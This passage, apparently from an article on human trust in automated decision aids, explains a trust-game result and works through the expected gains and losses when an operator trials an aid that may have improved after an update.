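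The participants may not have been over-trusting anyone. In the first 70 rounds, ten points sent to the partner that was always available came back as 30. Sent to the one available a third of the time, they came back as about 17 on average:

1/3 × 30 + 2/3 × 10 ≈ 17.

It made sense to favour the first partner while it was generous. Once it returned only ten points for ten, the others looked better because they had returned three times what they received when participants last saw them, so participants could move their points without excessive trust. Infrequent contact also seems to have affected attitudes, since participants gave the always-available partner a higher trust score after the game than they gave the other two.

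The argument for second chances also works better for people than for most machines, because a person who is trusted may try to deserve it, while an operator's trust does not improve the image from a fogged camera. Lucas and colleagues reject designing for over-trust in the workplace, because people who trust a machine too much may skip precautions and get hurt.

Operators do sometimes need to try out a system that they have reason to doubt, but this doesn't require miscalibrated trust. Take the operator who is right 75% of the time alone and whose aid has been right 60% of the time in fog. After an update, suppose there is a 20% chance that the aid is now right 85% of the time in fog and an 80% chance that nothing has changed. The operator should expect it to be right

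20% × 85% + 80% × 60% = 65% of the time.

If the operator follows the aid in 20 foggy cases as a trial, they will lose two right answers on average. If the aid has improved, they will gain one right answer in every ten later foggy cases. With a 20% chance of improvement, the expected gain exceeds the loss if more than 100 foggy cases lie ahead. The operator's trust is correct throughout the trial, and only their reliance is higher than usual. If the operator can see the aid's answers while still deciding alone, they can run the same trial without losing any right answers, by recording the aid's answers and later comparing them with what turned out to be true.
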